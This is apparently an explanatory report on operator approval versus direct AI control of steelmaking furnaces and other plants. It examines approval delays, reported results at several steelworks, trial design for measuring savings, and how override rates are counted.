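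If the operator takes 50 seconds to accept a suggested 60 megawatts, the scrap may have slumped, the foam may have collapsed, or a colleague may already have lowered the power. The software should read the sensors again and repeat the forecast before it sends anything. If 60 megawatts would still keep the furnace within its limits and improve on the current setting, the software sends it to the control system. Otherwise it withdraws the suggestion and displays the reason.

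Edits need the same check. If the operator changes 60 megawatts to 65, the optimiser did not choose the new setting, and its forecast for the panel at 60 megawatts no longer applies.

Accepting only part of a suggestion causes more trouble when the settings depend on each other. In the earlier worked example with a panel limit of 82 °C, the cheapest plan combined 3 extra megawatts for six minutes with 47 cubic metres of oxygen to supply 500 kilowatt-hours. If the operator accepts the power but rejects the oxygen, the furnace gets only 300 kilowatt-hours. The 100-tonne heat is then short by 2 kilowatt-hours per tonne, which by Köhle's formula leaves the steel about 3 degrees too cold. The software could recalculate the plan around the part the operator accepted, or offer the two changes only as a pair.

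A rejection is much more useful if the operator records a reason for it. A few buttons would be enough, such as "wet scrap", "poor foam", "sensor fault" and "no time to check". In the earlier burner-gas example, pressing "wet scrap" would have recorded the fact that was missing from the log. The list has to be short, or busy operators will probably press whichever button comes first.

The log entry should contain the suggestion, the sensor readings and model version behind it, and who answered it and when. It should also include the setting the software sent and the setting the furnace reached. Without those two settings, an engineer reviewing a bad heat cannot tell a poor suggestion from a good one that arrived too late.

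If nobody answers, the simplest fallback is to keep the current setting, but that is not always neutral. In this case, it leaves 70 megawatts heating a panel that is already too warm. The system could instead sound an alarm, alert a second person, or return the furnace to its ordinary melting programme. The interlocks stay active throughout.

### What a two-minute wait costs

Suppose the software suggests a cut of 5 megawatts and the operator accepts it two minutes later. During the wait, the furnace uses an extra

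5,000 kW × 2/60 h ≈ 167 kWh.

At the earlier example's price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that energy costs about €17. A furnace that lost this amount once per heat, at 25 heats a day, would use about 4,200 extra kilowatt-hours a day, worth roughly €420. Some of that energy still ends up in the steel, so the true loss is smaller.

The wait may be a bigger problem for the panel's temperature than for the electricity bill. In the earlier example, each extra megawatt held for six minutes warmed the panel by 4 °C. If the warming is steady, 5 megawatts for two minutes adds 5 × 4 × 2/6, or about 7 °C. A panel at 78 °C would pass its 82 °C limit before the operator pressed the button.

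A late increase usually does less harm. If the operator waits two minutes before adding 5 megawatts, the shortfall is the same 167 kilowatt-hours, which a furnace running at 70 megawatts makes up in about nine seconds.

A delay in approval also matters less when the change lasts longer. If the end time is fixed, a six-minute change accepted two minutes late loses a third of its effect, while a half-hour change loses about 7%. Approval therefore suits infrequent suggestions that hold for a long time.

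### Settings that change too fast for approval

Electrode position is the clearest case of a setting that nobody could approve in time. The protective logic in Yun and colleagues' controller acts on excess current within two seconds, which is barely enough time for an operator to read a message.

Pilots face a similar problem when an engine seems to fail during take-off. They have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop, and start braking if so. Above a speed called V1, they have to continue the take-off. Inagaki modelled the decision mathematically, allowing for false alarms and hesitant pilots. In this model, the pilot should decide when the plane is well below V1, and the computer should decide when the plane is very close to V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the circumstances.

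Inagaki also studied how the display affects the pilot's decision. An "Engine failure" message means stop before V1 and go after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. A display that reads "Go" or "Abort" removes that step. In experiments, however, improving the display alone did not make decisions as accurate as moving authority between pilot and computer did. This suggests that a furnace operator can act faster on "lower power to 60" than on "panel warming", but clear wording cannot make a decision that must be made in two seconds suitable for human approval.

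A melting plan leaves much more time, because it sets the power for the next several minutes and the bath and panels respond slowly enough for the operator to check the foam first. Production schedules leave even more time. *大模型上岗 唐钢加速“智”变* (Shi Yuan, 2026) reports that a planner at Tangsteel in Hebei province issues an AI-generated schedule to every department with a click. A hot-rolled coil there takes 12 days from order to delivery, so a ten-minute review adds almost no delay.

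Some jobs are slow overall but involve too many small steps to approve one by one. *Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) studied the plant that separates oxygen from air for Nanjing Steel. When the steelworks needs more oxygen, operators have 20 minutes to raise output by 5%, and they typically make 80 to 100 adjustments, or one every 12 to 15 seconds. Approving each adjustment would take nearly as much attention as making it. It would be more sensible for a person to approve the new output and the limits once, then let software make the adjustments.

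### How each arrangement goes wrong

An automatic controller for these changes once caused a serious accident at the same oxygen plant. An important sensor read about 2.6% below the true value. The controller relied heavily on that reading and made the wrong adjustments, which led to a nitrogen blockage, a fault in the part of the plant that purifies argon. The operators did not realise that the controller was behaving abnormally and switched it off only after an alarm. Their corrections were slow, and conditions passed the limit at which the plant is supposed to shut down. The accident lasted six hours. According to Yang and colleagues, the oxygen was far out of specification, which seriously affected steel production.

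Software that controls the furnace directly can immediately repeat an error caused by a faulty sensor, because it reads that sensor in every cycle. If an oxygen meter were drifting, the error would recur throughout the heat and in the heats that followed. If several furnaces ran on the same badly trained model, the model would produce the same error on all of them.

When a person must approve each suggestion, they have a chance to stop an error each time it repeats, but they may miss it. If a crew has a 30% chance of noticing the error in any one heat, the chance of missing it in all five heats is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The real figure would probably be higher, because the same people would be looking at the same misleading display each time. At the oxygen plant, an approver would have seen the same false reading that the controller used, and might well have approved its action.

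Approval helps only if the operator has information that the model lacks. Suppose 5 out of every 100 suggestions are harmful, and an operator with no extra information rejects one in ten at random. On average, that blocks 0.5 harmful suggestions and 9.5 useful ones. Rejecting at random helps only if the suggestions do more harm than good overall, and in that case the plant should switch the system off.

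Another operator can hear that the arc is unstable, or knows that rain soaked the scrap. This operator catches half of the harmful suggestions but also rejects one useful suggestion in ten, blocking 2.5 harmful suggestions and 9.5 useful ones. Ignoring the cost of delay, the check is worthwhile if a harmful suggestion costs at least 3.8 times what a useful one saves. A burned-through panel costs far more than that, but a few cubic metres of wasted gas may cost less.

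Approval also puts the check before the furnace changes, which matters because the effects of a mistake can take time to appear. Yang and colleagues built a training tool, the "shadow operator" of their title, that sometimes makes deliberate errors for trainees to catch. They tested it on two novices, one taught by the tool and the other by the plant's chief operator. The novice taught by the tool averaged 91.7 points out of 100 in the last six manual tests, against 85.3 for the other, and later took over sooner when the software went wrong. With one person in each group, these differences are weak evidence. Even the fastest takeover came 114 seconds after the error, largely because the plant reacts slowly. An approver could in principle have rejected the wrong setting before it took effect, if the number itself looked wrong.

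Requiring approval causes delay, uneven use and extra work. One shift may accept most suggestions while the next ignores them, so the plant gets different results from the same software. Tired people may also be less willing to use it. Inagaki cites an experiment in which fatigued participants, working on several tasks at once, became less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to. He also quotes the researcher William Rouse, who points out that people have the least attention to spare for a computer aid when they need it most. On a furnace, that could be when scrap has slumped, an electrode has snapped and the operator has three messages to answer.

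An accept button may also weaken the skills that operators need when the system fails. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes a laboratory simulation with thirty people. Automating the execution of decisions helped them most in normal operation, but they recovered less well from failures when they had not carried out the actions themselves. At level 5 the software carries out the actions, so a furnace operator who has pressed "accept" for a year may be out of practice at setting the power by hand.

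Another weakness of direct control is that the person and the software can work against each other. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally set the autopilot to abort the landing and climb. The pilot then tried to descend without properly cancelling that command. The autopilot corrected for the pilot's push as if it were a disturbance, the pilot pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed. A closed-loop furnace system needs a clear rule for such conflicts. If the operator sets the power to 65 megawatts by hand, the software should not change it back to 60 in the next cycle.

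### Google's data centres

Google has tried both arrangements for cooling its data centres. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced an advisory AI system that cut the energy used for cooling. According to Computer Weekly, it gave operators recommendations that they could put into practice.

Two years later, Google moved to direct control. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, say the idea came from the operators. They had learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but following the recommendations "required too much operator effort and supervision". They asked whether they could get similar savings without doing the work by hand.

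In the 2018 version, the software reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of different actions and discards those whose predictions are too uncertain. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre, where a local control system checks it against separate limits. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the controls switch automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, and the ordinary on-site rules then take over without a sudden jump in settings.

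Google also limited the software to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, accepting smaller savings for safety. At launch, cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% better. Gamble and Gao credit the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The season may also explain part of the improvement, since the period included a winter and one operator praised the software for learning to exploit cold weather.

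The 40% saving announced in 2016 and the 30% saving reported in 2018 come from different periods and operating limits, so they do not show that direct control saves more than advice. The operators' complaint is more informative, because it came from people who had used the advice and thought it worth following. Direct control also suited cooling, because Google's software acts every five minutes and cautious fallback rules can keep a building cool. A furnace full of liquid steel has fewer safe states to fall back on.

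Google's current practice is less clear. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that human operators review and implement the system's recommendations, with more automation planned. That sounds like the 2016 arrangement. Practice may vary between sites, or the magazine may have described the old system as the current one.

### Claims of autonomy in steelmaking

Direct AI control of arc furnaces is about thirty years old. In the 1990s an American company, Neural Applications Corp, offered the Intelligent Arc Furnace controller, which used neural networks to regulate the furnace. One network predicted how the furnace would behave, another learned to copy the existing regulator, and a third combined their outputs to improve on that regulator. Basic training took about ten minutes while the furnace ran. The advertised benefits were up to 8% less electricity, up to 25% less electrode consumption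 and up to 12% more output.

People still chose the goal, such as low power use at one plant and high output at another, but they did not approve each action. Conventional furnace regulators had never needed approval either, so this was a smaller change than it may sound.

Tangsteel's "one-button steelmaking" is harder to classify as either human approval or automatic control. Shi describes a worker in the converter control room who watches a screen and presses a button, after which the converter tilts and pours out its steel. Workers used to control the tilt by hand beside the furnace, where a small slip could cause an accident. The system also adds materials, blows oxygen and stirs the steel with argon automatically. Tangsteel reports 8.8% higher converter productivity.

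The button lets a person decide when tapping begins. By this account, the oxygen flow during the blow runs automatically, so pressing the button does not mean that the person approved it. Tapping at Tangsteel therefore resembles level 5, and blowing is probably at level 6 or above. Calling the whole process "autonomous" or "operator-controlled" would hide that difference.

Accounts of Baogang's converter in Inner Mongolia conflict more directly. Xinhua called it "fully closed-loop" in July 2026, but local reports from June describe a more limited system. Zhang Yuchao (2026), in *在包头，AI可以炼钢了！你敢信？*, writes that the AI learns to recognise the state of the blow, predict the final carbon content and temperature, and regulate the oxygen and lance height, and that this helps operators make better steel. A young steelworker there speaks of "AI-assisted operation". The system was running only on converter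 No. 1, which the team had chosen because its age and variable raw materials made it the hardest case.

In *内蒙古首个AI炼钢项目在包钢投用* (Cai Dongmei, 2026), the headline announces a shift from human judgement to autonomous control by data and algorithms, but the text says that the system and its dashboard help operators. Xinhua's phrase "autonomous algorithmic control" closely matches that headline, so the two may share a source, and Xinhua's article should not count as independent confirmation. Neither local report uses the phrase "fully closed-loop".

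Baogang may have increased the automation between June and July. Software may also adjust the oxygen and lance during the blow while operators supervise and handle the rest, which would make both descriptions partly right. Xinhua reports that heats became 1.5 minutes shorter, and Zhang reports that more than 92% met their targets for both carbon and temperature. A good advisory system could achieve the same results, so they don't show whether the software controls the furnace.

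A more useful check is whether the oxygen flow changes when the software calculates a new setting and nobody touches the controls. If the flow stays the same, the system is advisory, whatever its name. If it changes, the next things to find out are which other settings the software can change, in what share of heats it does so, and how an operator can stop it. The published accounts of converter No. 1 do not include this information.

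## What have steelworks reported after introducing these systems?

Steelworks that use these systems report lower energy use, fewer defects and shorter heats. Most of the figures come from the companies or their suppliers, usually with no clear baseline, and the most clearly described test lasted six hours. None of the plants below appears to have published how often its operators accept the advice.

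### iSteel-Expert at SiderPotenza

iSteel-Expert, the EU-funded project at the Pittini Group's SiderPotenza plant, finished in 2026 after three years. Tenova, which supplies technology to the metals industry, coordinated it. Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies, which developed the image analysis and anomaly detection, reports that the system passed validation under real industrial conditions and is still running.

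The system alerts operators and technicians to unusual conditions, and they decide how to respond. The published descriptions do not mention suggested power or gas settings, so the system is similar to a super-operator system but not a clear example of one.

The related papers deal with cameras and training. *EAFvision* (Akram, Siddique and colleagues, 2025) describes software that detects people, electrode clamps and smoke around a working arc furnace. The paper does not name the project, but the software matches the school's account of its camera work, and the head of the school's team is a co-author. In a comparison of several image-recognition models, light, fast ones were also the most accurate.

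Accuracy on a set of images is a poor measure of how useful the alerts are during a shift. If a camera system checks one image a second and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it raises about nine false alarms a day. Plant staff would need to know how many false alarms the system raised and how many real events it missed.

*Simulation Based Training for Industrial Operations* (2026) came out of the project's work on operator training. The project partner SIM4Future has also built a web-based furnace simulator where trainees run whole heats and see the consequences of their mistakes. The simulator logs response times, errors and repeated attempts. Massei, Sinelshchikov and Sina say in *Simulation-Based Training of Industrial Plant Operators* (2026) that tests of its effectiveness are still under way.

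The school mentions benefits for safety, efficiency and repeatability, and Pittini Group's *Innovation and Sustainability* also lists lower plant costs. Neither gives a figure, a trial design or an acceptance rate. iSteel-Expert is therefore evidence that a steelworks will install such a system and keep it running, but it doesn't yet show how much the system saves.

A newer project comes closer to giving advice on furnace settings. BFI, a German steel research institute, lists the arc furnace's electrical parameters among four uses for a system that would give operators real-time recommendations. BFI has so far described the project's targets but no results.

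### Outokumpu's Tornio works

Microsoft, a supplier to Outokumpu, published the main account of Outokumpu's steelworks in Tornio, Finland. According to Microsoft, the models there recommend temperature and timing ranges for melting scrap, which used to depend on the operator's intuition. The models also take into account what happened to the same batch of steel in earlier steps, and the operator decides whether to follow their recommendations.

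Microsoft reports that output rose by 10–15% "for certain processes" and that quality defects fell by as much as 40%, which is the best result rather than a typical one. It does not name the processes, the period or the baseline. It also reports that melting took less time and energy, but gives no numbers. The case study is part of a series called "Best of Business AI", which is unlikely to feature failed projects.

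At first, both the operators and the plant's leadership needed encouragement to act on recommendations that went against their habits. The chief technical officer, Stefan Erdmann, says his team explained the benefits again and then demonstrated them in two test cases. After those succeeded, several departments wanted to take part. Operators also became more supportive once they saw that the advice could improve their own results.

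### Tata Steel's IJmuiden works in 2018

*Tata Steel Europe*, a 2018 case study by Partnership on AI, is the oldest and fullest account of resistance to the models. It covers the company's plant at IJmuiden in the Netherlands, which then employed about 9,000 people and made 7 million tonnes of steel products a year. By late 2018, the plant was using about 15 AI models and developing 30 more. Some recommended blends of raw materials for coke, the fuel of the blast furnace. Another warned operators when a converter was about to slop, or spill foaming slag.

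The researchers interviewed executives, plant managers, project managers and data scientists, but no plant operators. Everything in the study about operators' attitudes therefore comes from people who wanted the operators to use the models.

Management reported that the programme raised EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) by about 13% in its first year with the same production staff. It also reported five dollars of benefit for every dollar invested. Half of the benefit came from savings on raw materials and about 30% from better yield. For one product, the rejection rate in a quality test fell by 95% in three months. Managers acknowledged that some of the models missed their targets.

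EBITDA is a poor measure of a model's effect because it moves with the price of steel and raw materials. A technical director at the plant said raw materials cost about 63% of revenue. If EBITDA were 10% of revenue, a 2% fall in raw material prices would add 1.26% of revenue to profit and raise EBITDA by almost 13% without any AI. Partnership on AI itself warns that the measure is limited for comparisons over time. The individual models had their own measures, such as a rejection rate, which are better evidence because steel prices do not affect them.

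One project manager said, "After we built models, we had to convince the operators to use the models." Operators were proud of the expertise they had built up over years, and they often trusted the old way of working over a model that nobody could fully explain. According to the managers, operators came to accept a model when it proved good at signalling a possible breakdown in the process. Involving operators early also helped. One plant manager made the data scientists spend two days a week inside the steel plant, and the teams built tablet displays that showed the reasons for a recommendation.

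The teams often chose simpler models because operators could understand them. This may not have hurt results much, since more advanced techniques did not always perform better in these projects. Operators were also more willing to support a model that saved raw materials or prevented slopping than one that used data on individual workers, even with the names removed.

Successful demonstrations seem to have helped persuade operators at both Tornio and IJmuiden to follow the advice, but neither account reports how much more often they did so afterwards. A successful demonstration shows only that the advice is sound on average, which does not help an operator recognise the one suggestion in twenty that is wrong.

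### Nanjing Steel, Yongyang and Nucor

Nanjing Steel built its forecasting and warning system with the technology company Huawei. Zhu reports that since the steelworks introduced the system, the share of liquid iron in the top quality grade has risen by more than ten percentage points, and energy use per unit of output value has fallen by 12%. Zhu gives no dates for the comparison.

Xinhua's English version changes the second figure to energy "per unit of output", which sounds like energy per tonne. The difference matters because output value depends on the steel's price. If the average tonne became 14% more valuable and took the same energy to make, energy per unit of value would fall by 12%. Nanjing Steel has been concentrating on high-strength and corrosion-resistant steels, which usually sell for more, so some of the improvement may not come from the furnaces.

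The forecast's accuracy of more than 90% also needs to be compared with a simple baseline. If the temperature stays within its normal band in 85% of two-hour periods, always predicting "no change" will be right 85% of the time. The forecast is valuable if it predicts the changes in the other 15%, and overall accuracy does not show whether it does.

In October, a press release about the company's work with Huawei, published on LiveNews.co.nz as *From Expertise to Intelligence* (2026), claimed that more than 300 AI applications were saving over 100 million yuan (about $15 million) a year. The applications range from visual inspection to production scheduling, so the total does not show how much advice on furnace settings saves.

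Yongyang's figures measure furnace performance more directly. According to Wallstreetcn, the share of converter heats that end with the right carbon content rose from 75% to 97%, and the length of a heat fell from 35 minutes to 30. The plant used 4.5 kilograms less iron and scrap per tonne of steel, and costs fell by more than 20 yuan per tonne. The cost saving is at least plausible given the other figures. If iron and scrap cost an assumed 2,500 yuan per tonne, using less metal would save about 11 yuan per tonne of steel, and shorter heats and less rework could account for the rest.

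Wallstreetcn's account is less clear about who makes the decisions at Yongyang. In one passage the model proposes the best settings before each heat, and in another it adjusts the blow in real time. If the second description is right, the improvement in carbon content is a result of closed-loop control and tells us little about how well advice to operators works. Wallstreetcn doesn't give the dates of the two periods or report what else changed between them. Its description of experienced workers moving from resisting the model to relying on it is largely the writer's guess, based on how a model at a chemical plant became more accurate.

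Nucor Steel–Arkansas has an arc furnace system that covers several of the settings a person might be asked to approve. Grice, Rendon and colleagues (2025) report in *AMI Artificial Intelligence Developments for EAF Optimization at Nucor Steel–Arkansas* that the system improved furnace performance and made the lining last longer through better control of power, chemical energy and the feed rate of reduced iron. Their conference abstract gives no figures or baseline. It uses the word "controls" and does not mention anyone approving a suggestion, so this too may be closed-loop control. Three of the four authors work for AMI, the supplier, and the fourth for Nucor.

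### A six-hour test in Brazil

Blast furnaces and converters give off gas that contains carbon monoxide, and a steelworks can burn this gas in place of natural gas. The supply is uneven because converters produce useful gas only while they are blowing oxygen. The storage tanks have limited room, so the plant burns any surplus in a flare.

*Real Case of Optimization in the Recovery and Use of Steelmaking Gases* (Machado, Farah and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that advises an integrated steelworks in Rio de Janeiro on managing these gases. The tool forecasts how much gas each part of the plant will produce and use, then searches for the cheapest plan that keeps the gas tanks between their upper and lower limits. It recommends when to start and stop collecting gas from each converter, how much of it to mix into the fuel for the blast furnaces' air heaters, and how much electricity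 to generate.

For six consecutive hours, operators at the steelmaker Ternium strictly followed recommendations from Vetta's tool on collecting and mixing gas. The mixing station used 17% less natural gas than in the adjacent period. Six of the paper's seven authors work for Vetta, and the seventh works for Ternium.

Machado and colleagues call this a controlled test, and it has a clear intervention, a measured outcome and a stated baseline, which is more than the other plants report. But it compares a single six-hour stretch with the hours around it. If natural gas use normally varies between such stretches with a standard deviation of 10%, the difference between two stretches has a standard deviation of about 14%, and a gap of 17% or more would occur by chance in more than one pair in five. The operators also knew they were taking part in a test and may have been more attentive than usual.

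Most of the tool's forecasts were more accurate during the test than on historical data. For blast furnace gas, for example, the average percentage error was 1.1%, down from 5.2%. Percentage errors rose in three forecasts: the supply of converter gas (from 3.8% to 10.7%), the level of the converter gas tank, and the air heaters' fuel use. The team attributes the first two increases to instability in the system that tracks the timing of heats. For all three, the root mean square error, which gives more weight to large misses, was still lower than on historical data. The tool's advice was about converter gas, so a second test with stable tracking would be useful.

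The paper's summary also describes the result as a 17% cut in carbon dioxide from burning the mixed fuel. But the team measured only natural gas, and the other gases in the mixture also release carbon dioxide, so emissions from the whole mixture would not fall by the same percentage.

Operators had to follow every recommendation during the test, so the result is an estimate of the advice's effect when nobody filters it. In normal use, results would be better if operators rejected bad suggestions and worse if they rejected good ones.

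### What else changes when the AI arrives

Nearly all the other results come from before-and-after comparisons, and the gains that Baogang and Tangsteel report seem to as well. These comparisons don't separate the AI's effect from the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the scrap, staff or equipment.

Changes in production schedules can distort before-and-after comparisons of a new AI system. Silva (2026) reports in *Pittini Group to halt production at two plants amid rising energy costs* that the group planned to stop steelmaking at SiderPotenza from 30 November to 4 December 2026, and that a company source expected another week-long stop in December. A furnace that has stood cold for a week needs extra energy to reheat its lining, so if engineers compared October with December, the restarts could hide a real saving from the AI system. Another Italian steelmaker,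 ORI Martin, moved production to the hours when electricity is cheap, which would cut the cost per tonne even if each heat used as much power as before.

Factors other than the system affect financial results even more. In the first 11 months of 2025, according to Wallstreetcn, steelmakers in Hebei, Yongyang's home province, made more than 16 times the profit of a year earlier. Almost any system a Hebei steelworks installed then would look like a good investment if managers judged it by profit.

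Some of the other changes are part of the AI project itself. Outokumpu fitted new sensors and brought its data together on one platform, and Tata Steel trained about 200 employees and moved its data to the cloud. A crew with accurate measurements will probably run a furnace better even if it ignores every AI suggestion. If most of the benefit comes from the sensors, a plant could get most of it without the AI, though this distinction may not matter to a plant deciding whether to buy the whole package.

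A second furnace without the AI makes the comparison much better. Suppose furnace A uses 400 kilowatt-hours per tonne before the AI is installed and 390 afterwards, while furnace B, which has no AI, goes from 405 to 398 over the same weeks. Furnace B's drop of 7 kilowatt-hours per tonne is a reasonable estimate of what furnace A would have saved anyway, so the remaining 3 can be attributed to the AI. This works only if the two furnaces receive similar scrap and nothing else changes at just one of them.

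### Alternating heats with and without advice

A plant with one furnace can compare heats instead. The software calculates suggestions for every heat, displays them for a random half, and only records them for the rest. Changes in scrap, staff, weather and equipment then affect both groups about equally. To make the groups more alike, the software can pair consecutive heats of the same steel grade and randomly choose which of the two gets the advice.

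The software has to make the random choice. If the crew chose, they might switch the advice off on difficult heats, and the advised heats would look better for that reason alone. The engineers should also decide in advance what to measure, such as electricity per tonne adjusted for tapping temperature, and include safety indicators such as how often a wall panel overheats.

The number of heats the trial needs depends on how much they vary. A standard formula is:

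n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of heats in each group, σ is the scatter between heats and δ is the saving to be detected. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real saving of δ. The best model of Zhuo and colleagues left a scatter of 18.6 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so detecting a saving of 5 kilowatt-hours per tonne takes 217 heats in each group, or 434 in total. A furnace that makes 25 heats a day would finish in about 17 days. Detecting a saving of 10 would take about 110 heats in total, or less than five days. A six-hour test on the same furnace would cover about six heats.

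Running some heats without the software's advice would cost little by the standards of a steelworks, and much of what is needed already exists. Before the Brazilian tool went into service, for example, its developers ran the models offline and compared their output with what was happening in the plant. The software would do much the same on the heats without advice.

Alternating between heats with and without advice has weaknesses. After a week of suggestions to cut the power earlier, a crew may start doing so on the heats without advice, which shrinks the measured difference even though the system caused the improvement. Heats also affect each other, because many arc furnaces keep some liquid steel and slag from one heat to the next. Switching the advice on and off by the week would reduce both problems, but the trial would take much longer, since a week's heats would then count more like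 one observation than 175.

Some benefits appear too slowly for this design to measure. Nucor's team reports a longer-lasting lining, but lining wear accumulates over many heats, and the advised and unadvised heats would wear away the same bricks. To measure the effect, a plant would have to alternate between whole linings, using advice for the life of one and none for the life of the next.

No steelworks appears to have published a trial that alternates heats in this way. Outokumpu's two test cases may have included some comparison, but Microsoft does not describe how Outokumpu ran them.

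### Counting only the accepted suggestions

A plant can overstate the benefit of its system, even with a year of complete records, if it counts only the heats on which operators accepted the advice. Operators are more likely to follow a suggestion when the heat is going normally, and to rely on their own judgement when the scrap is wet or the foam is poor.

Suppose 60 of every 100 heats are normal and 40 are difficult. Without advice, normal heats use 390 kilowatt-hours per tonne and difficult ones use 420, so the average is 402. Operators accept the advice on all the normal heats, where it saves 3 kilowatt-hours per tonne, and reject it on all the difficult ones. The same log then supports several very different claims:

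| Comparison | Apparent saving, kWh per tonne |
|---|---|
| Accepted heats (387) against rejected heats (420) | 33 |
| Accepted heats (387) against last year's average (402) | 15 |
| Accepted heats (387) against the same heats without advice (390) | 3 |
| All heats with the system (400.2) against all heats without it (402) | 1.8 |

Most of the 33 comes from the difference between easy and difficult heats. The 3 is accurate for the accepted suggestions, but multiplying it by the plant's whole output would overstate the saving by two-thirds, because the average saving across all heats, as reflected in the electricity bill, is 1.8.

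Even the saving of 3 kilowatt-hours per tonne would probably be too high if the plant took it from the optimiser's own predictions, which tend to be too favourable. Some accepted suggestions also save nothing because the operator was about to make the same change. If reading and dismissing the rejected suggestions distracts the crew enough to waste 2 kilowatt-hours per tonne on the difficult heats, the overall saving drops from 1.8 to 1 kilowatt-hour per tonne.

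The alternating trial avoids these errors if the plant compares all heats where advice was displayed with all heats where it was not, whether or not the operators followed it. In this example, the trial would on average show a saving of 1.8 kilowatt-hours per tonne, but confirming such a small saving would take about 3,300 heats, or more than four months. For 100-tonne heats and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the saving is worth €450 a day.

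If rejected suggestions had no effect, dividing the overall saving of 1.8 kilowatt-hours by the 60% acceptance rate gives the 3 kilowatt-hours saved on each accepted heat. A plant also needs the acceptance rate to interpret a low overall saving. The advice may be poor, which calls for a better model, or it may be good but seldom followed, which calls for work with the crews.

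## How often do operators reject or ignore the suggestions?

For super-operator systems now in use, no steelworks appears to have published an audited override rate, which is the share of suggestions that the approver rejects or changes. There doesn't seem to be even a rough figure for arc furnaces. Blast-furnace operators have worked with computer advice for more than 35 years, but most accounts say only that they usually follow it. The studies with firm numbers are of warehouses and shops.

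### One week's log, six override rates

Suppose a furnace crew receives 200 suggestions in a week. It accepts 120 unchanged, edits 14, rejects 16 and lets 50 expire. Within a few minutes of accepting them, it reverses 10 of the 120 by hand. The crew also switches the tool off for one night shift, during which the tool would have made another 40 suggestions.

| What counts as an override | Count | Rate |
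|---|---|---|
| Rejections, out of the suggestions somebody answered | 16 of 150 | 11% |
| Rejections, out of all suggestions displayed | 16 of 200 | 8% |
| Rejections and edits | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| Rejections, edits and expired suggestions | 80 of 200 | 40% |
| All of these, plus accepted changes reversed by hand | 90 of 200 | 45% |
| All of these, plus suggestions missed while the tool was off | 130 of 240 | 54% |

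The rate is 15% by the definition above, which leaves out ignored suggestions. For the same week, a supplier could truthfully quote 8% and a critic could quote 54%.

VAiron is a family of expert systems (software that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge) for ironworks. According to a 2010 account by its supplier, Siemens VAI (Klinger, Kronberger and colleagues, *Expert Systems Controlling the Iron Making Process in Closed Loop Operation*), operators typically have between 1 and 30 minutes to confirm or reject a suggestion. If nobody answers, the software makes the change in closed-loop mode and drops it in advisory mode. A plant that combined the logs from both modes could not tell from an unanswered message whether the change had been made.

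Edits vary too much in size to count equally. If the software suggests cutting the power from 70 to 60 megawatts, an operator who sends 61 has nearly agreed and one who sends 69 has nearly refused. A plant can record the share of the suggested change that the operator kept:

share kept = (setting sent − old setting) ÷ (setting suggested − old setting)

This gives 0.9 for the first operator and 0.1 for the second.

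Repeated messages also distort the count. If an operator disagrees with a power cut and the message returns every five minutes for half an hour, one disagreement counts as six rejections. It is better to count the whole episode once.

### The same rate from a careful crew and a careless one

Even a carefully defined rate does not show whether operators reject the right suggestions. For example, two crews might each receive 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them bad, and reject 100. The last row of the table uses an assumed saving of €50 for each good suggestion the crew accepts and an assumed cost of €2,000 for each bad one it accepts.

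| | Careful crew | Careless crew |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Bad suggestions rejected | 45 | 5 |
| Bad suggestions approved | 5 | 45 |
| Good suggestions rejected | 55 | 95 |
| Net result | €34,750 gained | €47,250 lost |

The careless crew does no better than the operator in the earlier example who rejected one suggestion in ten at random. Without an approver, the plant would lose €52,500, so this crew's 100 rejections reduce that loss by only €5,250.

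A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. Rejections may fall because the advice has improved, because the crew has stopped checking it, or because somebody has reworded the messages. *The Emergence of Explainability of Intelligent Systems* (Sardianos, Varlamis and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of wording outside industry, using energy-saving tips for people in university buildings. Adding facts about the money saved and the environmental benefit raised the acceptance ratio by 19%. A steelworks could probably raise acceptance in a similar way without making its suggestions more accurate.

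### Blast furnaces

*Expert System for Blast Furnace Operation at Kimitsu Works* (Amano, Takarabe and colleagues, 1990) reports that two blast furnaces at Nippon Steel's Kimitsu works used an expert system "at a high rate". The system's rules came from the most experienced operators, plant staff could change them, and its performance was reviewed at regular meetings. British Steel had a similar advisory system, and *STEELING A MARCH on plant control*, in Process Engineering, reports that "operator concurrence" with it was high. The article is undated but probably dates from the 1990s, because the system used a DEC Alpha computer.

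Neither source gives a number, and the two phrases may mean different things. "At a high rate" could refer to the share of time the system was in use, while "concurrence" suggests agreement with individual suggestions.

Other early systems mixed advice with direct control. *Application of AI techniques to blast furnace operations* describes a system at Kawasaki Steel's Mizushima works that told operators what to do and also set the hot-air blast temperature automatically. No acceptance rate seems to have been published for that system or for the supervisory computers at Rautaruukki's Raahe works in Finland, which *Computer systems for controlling blast furnace operations at Rautaruukki* describes.

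In Siemens VAI's account, Klinger and colleagues say that operators accepted advisory systems very well but that these systems did not reduce costs significantly, so high acceptance alone does not show that a system is successful. They argue that fine-tuning a furnace takes many small, linked corrections, and that operators cannot approve all of them one by one. For example, a change in coke alters the silicon in the iron and so requires a change in the slag at the same time. The company was selling closed-loop systems, so it had a reason to say this, but the rapid adjustments at Nanjing Steel's oxygen plant support the argument.

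### Hot-metal temperature at JFE Steel

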